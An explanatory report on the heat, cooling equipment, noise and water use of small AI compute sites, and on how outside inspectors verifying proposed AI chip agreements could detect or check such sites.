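# Cooling equipment, water use and visible heat at small AI compute sites: what outsiders can see and measure

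## Why does the heat of a small AI site matter to an inspector?

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and the power supply, network links and cooling they need. Data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) hold specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that train AI models on data and run the finished models for users. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, one such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Almost all this electricity turns into heat, which the operator must move out of the building before the equipment overheats. At a modern site, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a liquid usually picks up heat from metal plates in the server racks and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.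 Outsiders can hope to see, hear or measure only the outdoor part of this process.

Here, a small site means one with about 0.1 to 10 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the electricity that servers and network equipment use, excluding cooling and other overheads. The largest sites in Epoch AI's catalogue exceed 1,000 MW. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container, and a 10 MW site needs a building of roughly 2,000 square metres.

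### Rules on chips need addresses

Several governments already impose duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. Proposed international agreements go further and would have a verifier monitor chips above some threshold of computing capacity. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or state that checks whether the parties keep the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verifier's work into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Inspectors, cameras and power cut-offs all require a known location, so a verifier who cannot find undeclared sites can monitor only the chips that their owners declare.

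Only some of those addresses are publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million chips with a known owning company among the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data, but knowing the company does not reveal which building the chips are in. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its catalogue of AI data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The catalogue omits many sites below 100 MW. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had brought chips worth 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 at peak performance.

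Small sites matter to an inspector because serious AI training does not have to happen in one enormous building. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that low-communication training methods let many separate sites train one model together while exchanging updates only occasionally. They expect this to make large training runs harder for governments to detect. They also stress that these methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing how much of it they need. Dividing a run therefore does not eliminate its heat, but an inspector would find less of it at any one site.

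The proposed thresholds are low enough to cover much of this range. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table, the treaty draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would require a licence for 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second or more, about 500 H100-equivalents if counted in 8-bit operations, the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training. An inspector verifying such an agreement would have to consider buildings that draw less power than a supermarket.

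### Electricity in, heat out

Energy is conserved, so the energy that enters a site over any period equals the energy that leaves it plus any change in the energy stored there. Batteries, water tanks and warm walls can hold energy for minutes or hours, but the stored amount hardly changes over days, so the energy leaving the site about equals the energy entering it. The electricity used by computers becomes heat because they do no lasting mechanical work and export no fuel. Fans and pumps move air and water, but friction soon turns that motion into heat as well. A refrigeration machine carries heat outdoors and adds the electricity used by its own compressor to the heat load.

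Nearly all the electricity a site uses becomes heat there. Data Center Dynamics' *Combining heat and compute* gives the rule as one kilowatt-hour of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, and quotes Astrid Wynne of the equipment firm Techbuyer, who says less than 0.1% of the energy goes into data. The network engineer Thomas Bellman is more cautious. In *Energy Efficiency* (2019), a message to a mailing list of network operators, he allows up to 1% for light and electrical signals that leave through cables and noise that escapes through the walls, all of which becomes heat elsewhere. Operators treat the matter as settled, and Microsoft's *Modern datacenter heat energy reuse* (2026) opens with the law of conservation of energy. None of these sources reports a measurement, but the physics makes one hardly necessary, and the sources disagree only about a fraction far smaller than the error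 of any remote sensor.

Metering a site's electricity therefore also measures its heat. A site that draws 1 MW from the grid gives off 1 MW of heat, whatever its computers are doing. If the operator also burns fuel on site to generate power, the engines or turbines add waste heat, and the total exceeds the electricity the site uses. Heat depends on actual power use, not the rating on the building permit. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a site built for 10 MW would usually give off 6 to 8 MW.

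To estimate a site's IT power from its heat, an inspector needs its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total site energy divided by IT energy over the same period. The heat the site must remove equals its IT power multiplied by its PUE. PUE varies considerably between sites. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while Verizon's *Data center environmental performance public disclosure* (2026) gives 1.64 for a site in Saint-Denis, France, in the same year. With 1 MW of IT power, a site would produce 1.09 MW of heat at the first ratio and 1.64 MW at the second. An annual average also doesn't show the effect of hot weather, when cooling equipment works hardest, so Epoch AI uses a separate "peak PUE", the ratio of installed capacities, with default values of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

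Energy conservation determines how much heat leaves a site, but not how much of it is sensible or latent. Sensible heat raises temperature, so a thermometer can detect it. Latent heat evaporates water and leaves in the vapour without warming the air that carries it. A megawatt of purely sensible heat would warm about 83 cubic metres of air every second by 10 °C. The same megawatt as purely latent heat would leave in about 1.5 tonnes of water vapour an hour, and the air carrying it need not be warmer than its surroundings. Real evaporative equipment releases heat in both forms.

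Water records reflect latent heat, the heat a site removes by evaporating water. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper on the twenty largest operators, defines the usual measure, water usage effectiveness (WUE), as litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. A site with 1 MW of IT power running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so a WUE of 1 would mean 8.76 million litres of water. A site that uses only dry air cooling can report a WUE close to zero while still releasing all the power it draws as heat.

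### Three sizes of site

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse detection at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.1, 1 and 10 MW of IT power if the hardware is H100s. The third column below shows that IT power multiplied by the lowest and highest PUE just given. The last column shows the IT power needed for the same capacity with Nvidia's newest chips.

| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | IT power with H100s | Total heat with H100s | IT power with newest chips |
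|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.11–0.16 MW | 0.03 MW |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.1–1.6 MW | 0.28 MW |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 11–16 MW | 2.8 MW |

The figure of one kilowatt per H100 is somewhat low. To estimate the power of all the AI chips in the world, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to account for the rest of the server, the network, cooling and other infrastructure. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a whole site would draw 1.75 kilowatts per H100, slightly above the top of the range in the table. The three sizes are order-of-magnitude estimates, too rough to give a chip count to two digits.

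### Less heat for the same computing

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a given amount of computing produces less heat every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a Nebraska data centre last updated in September 2026, lists an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents at 395 MW at the same site, or about 0.44 kilowatts each.

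Those averages understate the change because they mix old chips with new. Each building at Omaha has the same estimated IT power, 79 MW. That is about 2.0 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in the first building, which opened in 2024, 0.7 in the third (2026), and 0.2 in the projected fifth (2028). Epoch AI infers the power partly from cooling equipment in satellite images, and the chips from what Google probably had at the time. The land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty in May 2026, so the 2028 figures are forecasts.

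However, hardware already on sale gets most of the way there. For its Vera Rubin system, now in full production, NVIDIA specifies 40,000 chips and 700 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations per second in a 100 MW installation. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> such operations per second, so the installation equals about 354,000 H100-equivalents at 0.28 kilowatts each. The Vera Rubin figure is the manufacturer's peak, as is the H100 figure that defines an H100-equivalent.

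Longer trends roughly agree with these cases. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Epoch AI puts the improvement for leading chips at about 40% a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies a rate nearer 30%. At any of these rates, the heat from a fixed amount of computing halves in two to three years.

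A threshold written in H100-equivalents will thus apply to fainter and fainter sources of heat, while one written in megawatts will allow more and more computing. Better training methods also reduce the heat an inspector must detect, because they lower the amount of computing a dangerous model requires. Koopmanschap and Barten expect regulators to have to lower their thresholds in response. The industry's total heat is still rising, because companies add chips faster than efficiency improves, but that does little to help an inspector find one building. Hardware that went missing before an agreement began would be somewhat easier to find, because some of it would be H100s and other chips of that generation, which still run as hot as when they were new.

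### Finding a site and checking one

A verifier can use heat to search for an unknown site among many buildings, or to check a site that other evidence has already made suspect. The same instrument can be good for confirmation but nearly useless for search, because a search covers many innocent buildings and can produce too many false alarms.

That number grows quickly as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Suppose a test flags 90% of undeclared AI sites and wrongly flags 5% of all other data centres. If inspectors ran it on 20,000 data centres, ten of them undeclared AI sites, it would flag nine of the ten and about 1,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Now suppose a shipping record or a whistleblower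 has already raised the probability that a particular building is an undeclared site to 50%. A positive result from the same test would raise it to about 95%. These error rates are invented, but any test with a modest false-alarm rate behaves this way. A real search would also be harder than this example, which assumes that somebody has already sorted data centres from other buildings. In the United States alone, a steady 0.1 MW load would have to stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

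Heat is also weak evidence of what a building is for. Cold stores, telephone exchanges, hospitals and paper mills run day and night too. Cryptocurrency mines are even more similar to AI sites, because they are full of chips running at constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and conclude that a 10 MW load does not by itself identify a site as an AI site. Even an inspector who was certain about the chips would not know from that whether they were training models or answering users' questions, because the same hardware does both. Epoch AI says that it sometimes does not know which company is using a data centre, even after a full analysis.

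Heat also doesn't give a precise measure of the amount of computing. One megawatt of IT power corresponds to about 500 H100-equivalents at Omaha's oldest building and about 3,500 with Vera Rubin, a sevenfold range that doesn't include uncertainty about PUE or idle time.

Heat is more reliable for ruling out activity at a site than for confirming it. If a building gives off a total of 50 kilowatts, its computers use no more than that. At 0.28 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 50 kilowatts can run about 180 H100-equivalents, so the site cannot be running 1,000. This limit rises as chips become more efficient, and it holds only if the verifier has counted all the heat, including any that leaves as vapour or through a pipe to neighbouring buildings.

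## What equipment carries the heat outdoors, and what does each kind look and sound like?

To account for all of a site's heat, an inspector has to know where it comes out. Air or liquid carries heat away from the chips and passes it to water or refrigerant, which flows through pipes to equipment on the roof or beside the building. Large fans there move the heat into the outdoor air.

Heat flows on its own only from something warmer to something cooler, so the weather limits the choice of equipment. Outdoor air at 20 °C can cool 35 °C water directly, but on a 40 °C day the operator must either run a refrigeration machine or evaporate water. How a site cools its water on the hottest days largely determines the size and noise of its outdoor equipment and how much extra electricity it uses.

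### Air conditioners and chillers

A packaged air conditioner is a factory-built refrigeration unit. Refrigerant boils in an indoor coil and absorbs heat from the room. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outdoor air. Fans then blow outdoor air across a second coil, the condenser, where the vapour releases its heat and turns back into liquid. An air-cooled chiller works the same way but cools water, which pumps send around the building. The whole chiller stands outdoors and can serve many rooms.

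Both come in nearly any size a small site could need. Airedale (2025), a cooling manufacturer, lists condensers and dry coolers from 3 to 1,900 kW and chillers from 30 to 3,000 kW. Six 2 MW chillers, plus spares, could handle a 10 MW site that gives off 12 MW of heat.

Hot weather rarely prevents these machines from working. Airedale's *TurboChill DCS* works in air of up to 55 °C, and Trane advertises one model for rooftops as hot as 63 °C in *High-Performance Chillers for High-Density Data Centers* (2025). But they use more electricity on hot days. According to Mitsubishi Electric's *MECH-iC Data Sheet* (2026), a chiller in 42 °C air draws 305 kW to remove 1,207 kW of heat from the building. Its fans then have to release the sum of the two, about 1.5 MW, outdoors.

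From above, a chiller looks like a long box with rows of round fans on top. In a sharp image, the fans can appear as dark holes. Epoch AI identified the chillers at a large site in Abilene, Texas, as a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each. From the street, an observer may see finned coils along the sides and compressors underneath, or only a screen wall. The screen usually has no roof because the hot air must escape upward. The outdoor half of a packaged air conditioner is a smaller box with one or a few fans.

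This equipment is too common to reveal a compute site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data in which packaged units serve 43% of commercial buildings. Central chillers serve only 3%, but those buildings hold 19% of commercial floor space, so a chiller on a hospital, hotel or mid-sized office is unremarkable. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe a 0.1 MW site in a container as having no noticeable external cooling. This is slightly overstated, because the container needs outdoor condensers. They could be visible in an aerial photograph, but would look like the condensers at any shop.

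### Dry coolers and wetted pads

A dry cooler is an outdoor radiator. Warm water or a water-glycol mixture flows through finned tubes while fans pull air past them. It has no compressor, so it cannot cool the liquid below the temperature of the air, and in practice the liquid leaves several degrees warmer than the air. One data sheet, *Dry cooler GFHV WD 080.2MF/12E-54-0EXT.1KUM* (2026), describes a two-fan unit that removes 109 kW by cooling water from 40 to 35 °C in 25 °C air. On a 35 °C day it could not supply water at 35 °C. Dry coolers therefore suit cool climates, or servers that tolerate warm water, as many liquid-cooled ones do.

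A single dry cooler can reject about 2 MW of heat. Kelvion's *V-Shape Dry Cooler* range runs from 6 to 2,140 kW, with 1 to 22 fans, and Kaltra's *Mistral-W* (2020) range fits up to 2,000 kW and 18 fans into less than 12.5 metres. From above, dry coolers look much like chillers. They have no compressors, which is easier to see from the side, where a dry cooler is mostly coil and pipe.

Some dry coolers have wetted pads in front of their air intakes. Water trickling through the pads evaporates and cools the incoming air before it reaches the coil. This can cool the air no further than the wet-bulb temperature, which is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth would show. In 35 °C air, the wet-bulb temperature is about 19 °C at 20% relative humidity but about 30 °C at 70%, so the pads help far more in a desert than in the tropics. Kelvion and Kaltra offer evaporative cooling as an option on otherwise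 dry machines. In an aerial image, the box and fans look the same with or without the pads. A person on the ground might see a water supply and the pads themselves, which are thick corrugated panels along the sides that are damp only in hot weather.

### Cooling towers

In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down over plastic sheets while a fan draws air up past it, and the small part of the water that evaporates cools the rest. Some towers keep the process liquid inside a closed coil and spray water over the outside. The wet-bulb temperature is again the lower limit for cooling, so towers cool less effectively in humid heat, and in winter they need protection from ice. Many towers serve indoor water-cooled chillers, which provide the cooling that the tower cannot do alone.

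A cooling tower is usually taller than a chiller, with slatted air intakes on its sides and one or two big fans in round collars on top. In cold weather a white plume may rise from it. At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A single fan of that size could serve any small site. Smaller rooftop towers exist for ordinary commercial buildings.

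Koopmanschap and Barten say cooling tower arrays become economical at 5 to 10 MW, so only the largest of the small sites would use them. A tower there would be a real clue, because buildings that small rarely have one. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

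The types are harder to tell apart than these descriptions suggest. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

### Buildings that breathe outside air

Some data centres do without outdoor machinery. Fans draw filtered outside air through openings in the walls, push it past the servers and blow it out again. This works as long as the air is cool, clean and neither too dry nor too damp. In hotter weather the operator has to chill the air or wet it.

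According to Epoch AI, the standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's method of estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't cover such buildings, although the organisation expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Other air-cooled buildings have more noticeable cooling equipment. Ramboll's *Preliminary Sound Modeling Report* (2023), for a planned data centre in Chantilly, Virginia, lists nine air-handling units on each side of the building, behind slatted openings, and 115 exhaust fans on the roof.

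Even a building with no equipment on its roof needs large openings for air. If air enters at 2 metres per second, a typical design speed, each megawatt needs about 40 square metres of intake. The walls, seen from the street, may therefore be more informative than satellite images of the roof.

### How many fans does one megawatt need?

The volume of air follows from the power and the temperature rise:

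airflow = power ÷ (air density × heat capacity × temperature rise)

Removing 1 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C requires an airflow of 1,000,000 watts ÷ (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·°C × 10 °C), or about 83 cubic metres per second. That would replace all the air in a 250-cubic-metre flat every three seconds. If the air warmed by 20 °C, half the flow would be enough.

The 109 kW dry cooler moves 37,756 cubic metres of air an hour with two fans, or 5.2 cubic metres per second each, and warms the air by 9 °C. Sixteen such fans would carry away the megawatt of heat. LU-VE's *Gas Cooler XDHV1X 4145*, built for the carbon dioxide refrigeration used in supermarkets and cold stores, has slower 91-centimetre fans that each move 4.4 cubic metres per second, so a megawatt would take nineteen.

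Supermicro's *Dry Cooler LCS-SDCT-010W1001*, sold for liquid-cooled servers in capacities from 1 MW, measures 2.45 by 12.2 metres, about 30 square metres. LU-VE's machine, scaled up, would cover nearly the same area. The Mitsubishi Electric chiller measures 9.5 by 2.3 metres, which works out to 18 square metres per megawatt of cooling. It is more compact because its compressors make the coil much hotter than the air, and a hotter coil can be smaller. A 1,768 kW model in the same frame takes up 12 square metres per megawatt.

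The equipment that releases 1 MW of heat would cover two or three parking spaces, not counting clearance for maintenance and fresh air. A site releasing 0.1 MW needs about two fans on 3 square metres. A site releasing 10 MW needs about 160 fans on 300 square metres, which is a lot of machinery for a building of 2,000 square metres. These figures are for heat rather than IT power, so a site with 1 MW of IT power would need 10% to 60% more equipment.

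A photograph can show fans that aren't running, because sites install spare chillers. WorkingBuildings' *Project Heartland Environmental Noise Study* (2026), an acoustic report on a campus planned in Coal City, Illinois, describes 14 chillers for each 24 MW block, of which 12 normally run. A small site keeps a larger share of its chillers in reserve. If one chiller can carry the whole load, the operator will probably install two.

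### What the fans sound like

Manufacturers rate a machine's noise by its sound power, the acoustic energy it emits per second, while a microphone measures sound pressure, which falls with distance. Engineers express both in decibels (dB), usually with "A-weighting", a filter that mimics human hearing and gives the unit dBA. Decibels are logarithmic, so doubling the number of identical fans adds 3 dB, and doubling the distance from a compact source in the open lowers the sound pressure level by 6 dB. A change of 10 dB sounds roughly like a doubling or halving of loudness.

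The two-fan dry cooler has a sound power of 86 dBA. Sixteen fans are three doublings of two, which adds 9 dB for a total of 95 dBA. For a machine on open ground, the level at *r* metres is about the sound power minus 20 log₁₀(*r*) minus 8, so at 100 metres the sixteen fans would produce 95 − 40 − 8 = 47 dBA. The same data sheet gives 54 dBA at 10 metres for one unit. Adding 9 dB for the extra fans and subtracting 20 dB for the greater distance gives 43 dBA at 100 metres. Either result is somewhat quieter than conversation. Walls, soft ground and wind can shift the level by several more decibels.

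Equipment that removes similar amounts of heat can differ greatly in noise. Five LU-VE units, enough for 1 MW, have slow fans that turn at 610 revolutions per minute, and together they would produce 36 dBA at 100 metres. Mitsubishi Electric's 1.2 MW chiller has a sound power level of 108 dBA, which gives 60 dBA at the same distance. The 24 dB difference is a factor of 250 in sound energy. Coffman Engineers' *Environmental Sound Analysis* (2024), for a data centre in Puyallup, Washington, lists sound power levels of 104 dBA for a chiller, 107 for a fluid cooler and 108 for a cooling tower, equivalent to 56 to 60 dBA at 100 metres.

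Fan speed explains much of the spread. Ramboll lists one of the Chantilly roof fans at 91 dBA at full speed and 87 dBA at 83% speed. That agrees with the usual engineering rule that sound energy rises with the fifth power of fan speed, which makes a fan 15 dB quieter at half speed. A site with variable-speed fans will therefore be loudest on hot afternoons and may become inaudible on cool nights, even if its computers run constantly.

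Buildings that rely on outside air can instead be louder in cool weather. In *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024), neighbours of one such building reported that it made little noise above 21 °C and grew louder as the temperature fell, peaking at about 10 °C, when its fans were drawing in the most air. These were impressions rather than measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

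Fans also hum, because each blade produces a pulse of pressure as it passes a fixed part of the housing. Processing Magazine's *Understanding fan acoustics* gives the frequency of these pulses, called the blade-pass frequency, as the number of blades times revolutions per minute, divided by 60. A seven-blade fan at 975 revolutions per minute hums at 114 hertz, a low note close to the hum of an electrical transformer. Unevenly spaced blades spread the tone over a wider band, and so do many fans running at slightly different speeds.

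The table compares the equipment types for a site that must remove about 1 MW of heat. Noise levels are given for a distance of 100 metres in the open, without silencers. The areas exclude clearance and spare units.

| Equipment | Outdoor area | Fan noise | Water use | Extra electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged units with outdoor condensers | About 30 m², in several boxes | From about 36 dBA with slow fans; more if compressors are outdoors | None | Similar to a chiller |
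| Air-cooled chiller | 12–18 m² | 56–60 dBA | None | About 25% of the heat removed at 42 °C; less in cool weather |
| Dry cooler | About 30 m² | 43–47 dBA; less with slow fans | None | 2–4% at full fan speed |
| Dry cooler with wetted pads | About 30 m² plus pads | As for a dry cooler | In hot weather | 2–4%, plus a small pump |
| Cooling tower | Smallest per megawatt at large scale | About 60 dBA for one tower | Whenever it runs wet | Fans and pumps, plus any indoor chiller |
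| Outside air | Little beyond wall and roof openings | Varies with fan speed and weather | None unless the air is wetted | Fans only, until the weather is too hot |

### Two noise disputes

Great Oak, a subdivision in Prince William County, Virginia, is about 180 metres from a cluster of Amazon data centres. Potomac Local's *Data center noise still shakes homes in Great Oak* (2025) reports that residents had complained of a constant low-frequency noise since 2022, and that Amazon cut the level by about 10 dB in 2024 by replacing rooftop fans and adding acoustic shrouds. After two and a half years, the noise was "better but not resolved", according to a timeline in *Great Oak Update* (2024).

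The county then hired an acoustician, David Nelson, to measure the remaining noise. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) reports that he set up two meters at a time for several days in April 2025. The A-weighted levels were almost identical at both places and rose and fell with the traffic. He concluded that a single spot measurement could not separate the noise of the data centres from that of the road.

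Nelson could identify the data centres' noise only by comparing two streets. He treated the street with lower bass levels as traffic noise alone, subtracted its levels from the readings on the noisier street, and attributed a rise of 2 to 4 dB in the low frequencies to the data centres. A steady 55-hertz tone averaging about 51 dB was present at every location and hour. A five-blade fan turning at 660 revolutions per minute would produce that tone, but Nelson did not trace it to a machine. A much stronger 90-hertz tone appeared on weekday mornings, and he had heard that it came from a railway yard.

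*Bonneville Ln Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) provides a further check from a street elsewhere in the county with no data centre reported nearby. Nelson recorded the same daily rise and fall as at Great Oak, and the same two humps in the spectrum, at 63 hertz from engines and 1,000 hertz from tyres. An inspector who matched a Great Oak recording to a template of "data centre noise" would therefore have been matching mostly car noise.

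The second dispute concerns a bitcoin mine near Granbury, Texas, which is far larger than a small site. It holds nearly 60,000 computers, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that some families live less than 100 yards from it. Residents' meters showed just under 85 dB. A study that the county paid for found about 60 dB close to the mine and 35 to 53 dB in neighbourhoods within a mile, but could not confirm that the mine was running normally at the time. According to the Dallas Observer, the operator's website cites a third analysis that found 63 to 78 dB.

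These figures may all be right, since they come from different distances and times, and the operator was replacing fans with liquid cooling, 67% of them by October 2025. A county commissioner told The Texas Tribune that on some days she could hear the mine from her home six miles away. Sound can carry that far when wind and temperature bend it back toward the ground, but her account is weak evidence of how far the noise carries on an ordinary night. A verifier can learn little from a decibel reading without knowing the distance, the weather, the weighting and the load on the computers.

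### Why noise suits confirmation better than search

Background noise limits how far away a microphone can usefully measure a cooler. According to Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), an analyst can calculate a source's contribution only if switching it on raises the total by more than 3 dB, so the source must be at least about as loud as the background. WorkingBuildings measured night-time backgrounds near 30 dBA at two rural spots in Illinois. The sixteen-fan cooler, which produces 47 dBA at 100 metres, would match that background about 700 metres away. Coffman Engineers recorded an overnight average of 46 dBA in the industrial park at Puyallup, where the same cooler would match the background at only 110 metres.

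Searching 10,000 square kilometres of quiet countryside would take more than 6,000 microphones if each covered a radius of 700 metres, and about 250,000 if each covered 110 metres. The real numbers would be higher, because air and ground absorb some of the sound. The microphones would also pick up fans at farms, cold stores and supermarkets, which can be the same models.

Very small loads may not be audible even from nearby. Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026) describes a day of measurements at a working data centre in Conyers, Georgia, built for 2 MW of computing. Its outdoor noise sources include five 500 kW air-conditioning units and ten 40 kW units. At roughly 75 to 200 metres, the cooling equipment was "essentially inaudible", and frogs in a pond were louder. But the site was drawing only 120 kW of a possible 2,600 kW, so the measurements show how quiet a load of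 about 0.1 MW can be, but not how loud the site would be at its full 2 MW of computing.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that a site is idle. Noise limits also give operators an ordinary reason to quieten their equipment. WorkingBuildings modelled the planned 720 MW Illinois campus with silencers on every chiller and barrier walls around some yards. It predicted at most 41 dBA at the nearest homes, which is within the state's night-time limit. The larger silencers remove 31 to 39 dB between 500 and 2,000 hertz but only 10 dB at 63 hertz. The remaining noise is mostly a low rumble, and Nelson Acoustics warns that A-weighting regularly understates it. An inspector should record the separate frequency bands as well as the total.

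The inspector can leave a sound meter running at a suspected building for several days, with a second one out of earshot as a reference. Nelson expects industrial noise to stay nearly constant or vary with temperature and humidity, while traffic noise varies by about 10 dB over a day. A hum that continues overnight for weeks shows that something in the building needs cooling around the clock.

Someone with access to the equipment yard can use sound to help measure the heat. Dividing the frequency of the blade-pass tone by the number of blades gives the fan's speed, and for a given machine the airflow is roughly proportional to speed. If a seven-blade fan on the 109 kW dry cooler hummed at 57 hertz instead of 114, it would be turning at half speed and moving about half the air listed on the data sheet. Thermometers in the intake and exhaust would give the temperature rise, and the airflow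 formula would then give the heat leaving through that fan.

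## What does liquid cooling change?

Air-cooled and liquid-cooled buildings can use the same outdoor machines, but liquid cooling changes which of them an operator needs. In an air-cooled server, fans blow cool air over metal fins on the chips. A liquid-cooled server uses a liquid in place of some or all of that air, because liquid carries far more heat in the same volume. Operators have turned to liquid because AI racks now produce too much heat for air cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) gives the power draw of traditional air-cooled racks as 7 to 10 kW, while AI racks can draw more than 100 kW.

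### From the chip to the outdoor air

Direct-to-chip cooling uses a cold plate, a metal block with narrow internal channels that sits on the chip. Coolant flows through the channels, picks up heat and runs through hoses to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet that contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There the coolant passes its heat to a separate loop of facility water. Supermicro sells a 250 kW CDU that fits inside a rack and a 1.3 MW one that stands in the row of racks, so a 1 MW site might need only one of the larger units and a spare.

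The facility water then carries the heat towards the outdoors. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes two common routes. In one, a chiller cools the facility water and passes the heat to a separate water loop, which runs to a cooling tower. In the other, the warm water goes straight to a dry cooler and comes back cool enough to use again.

In immersion cooling, whole servers sit in a bath of liquid that does not conduct electricity, which replaces the cold plates. In a single-phase bath, pumps carry the warm liquid to a heat exchanger. In a two-phase bath, the liquid boils at the surface of the chips, and the vapour condenses overhead and drips back. Both types can send heat to the same kind of facility water loop that cold plates use, so an observer outdoors cannot tell a bath from cold plates. Baths are less common. Ko and colleagues call direct-to-chip cooling the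 industry standard for dense AI racks and say that cost and the difficulty of converting existing halls limit the use of immersion. Microsoft lists its two-phase baths as an experiment from 2021 and direct-to-chip cooling as its standard from 2026.

Some small sites may have no facility water. Supermicro offers 180 and 240 kW units that use room air to cool the liquid from the chips, intended for buildings without a water supply or cooling tower. The building's ordinary air conditioning then has to remove the heat, so nothing outdoors shows that the servers are liquid-cooled.

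### Nearly the same heat

Chips produce the same heat for a given amount of power whether they are cooled by liquid or air, so liquid cooling reduces a site's heat only by saving some of the electricity used for fans, pumps and refrigeration. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated cooling systems in 57 cities and found that liquid cooling used 25% to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures. If cooling an air-cooled site takes 10% of its IT power, this saving lowers the site's total heat by only 2% to 5%.

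The reduction can be larger when the air-cooled system is wasteful. In Ko and colleagues' model of a 2.1 MW hall in Tampa, Florida, a warm-water loop cut annual electricity use, and therefore heat, by 38%. Just over half the saving came from removing the fans inside the servers. By the model's figures, those fans used about 29% of the air-cooled hall's IT power, which seems high. PUE would not show the saving from removing the fans, because server fans are counted as IT equipment.

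Warmer coolant increases a server's power use because transistors leak more current when they are hotter. Zhang and colleagues derive an increase of about 0.28% per °C from measurements on a server that was training a model. At that rate, raising the coolant from 20 to 45 °C would add about 7% to the heat from the same computation.

### The share that air still carries

In most liquid-cooled servers now running, only the hottest parts have cold plates, and air cools the rest. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled power and 18 kW of air-cooled power for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so air carries about 13% of the heat. Ko and colleagues say liquid may capture more than 70% of the heat in practice, and they assume 80% in their Tampa study. At a 1 MW site, those figures leave 130 to 300 kW of heat for air conditioners to remove.

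Water at 45 °C is too warm to make cold air, so Ko and colleagues had to add a small air-cooled chiller to their warm-water design just for the room. A site with such hybrid servers will usually have some ordinary cooling equipment beside its dry coolers.

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, has no server fans. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, liquid cools every chip and networking component, and the room can be as warm as summer air. The building still has other sources of heat. For example, the battery-backed power supply in the Tampa model is 94% efficient, so it releases 64 kW into the room for every 1 MW it delivers to the servers.

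### Why a few degrees decide the equipment

By Masanet's rule of thumb, water leaves a dry cooler 5 °C warmer than the outdoor air, so a loop that needs 45 °C water can run without a chiller until the air reaches 40 °C. The table applies this rule to the liquid-cooling classes defined by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, using the water temperatures that Ko and colleagues list.

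| ASHRAE class | Warmest facility water supply | Warmest air in which a dry cooler is enough |
|---|---|---|
| W17 | 17 °C | 12 °C |
| W27 | 27 °C | 22 °C |
| W32 | 32 °C | 27 °C |
| W40 | 40 °C | 35 °C |
| W45 | 45 °C | 40 °C |

Equipment in the first class needs refrigeration or evaporation for much of the year in most inhabited places, while equipment in the last class needs them only in extreme heat. Ko and colleagues modelled a dry cooler in Tampa and found that it could not hold water at 32 °C in summer but could hold it at 45 °C all year.

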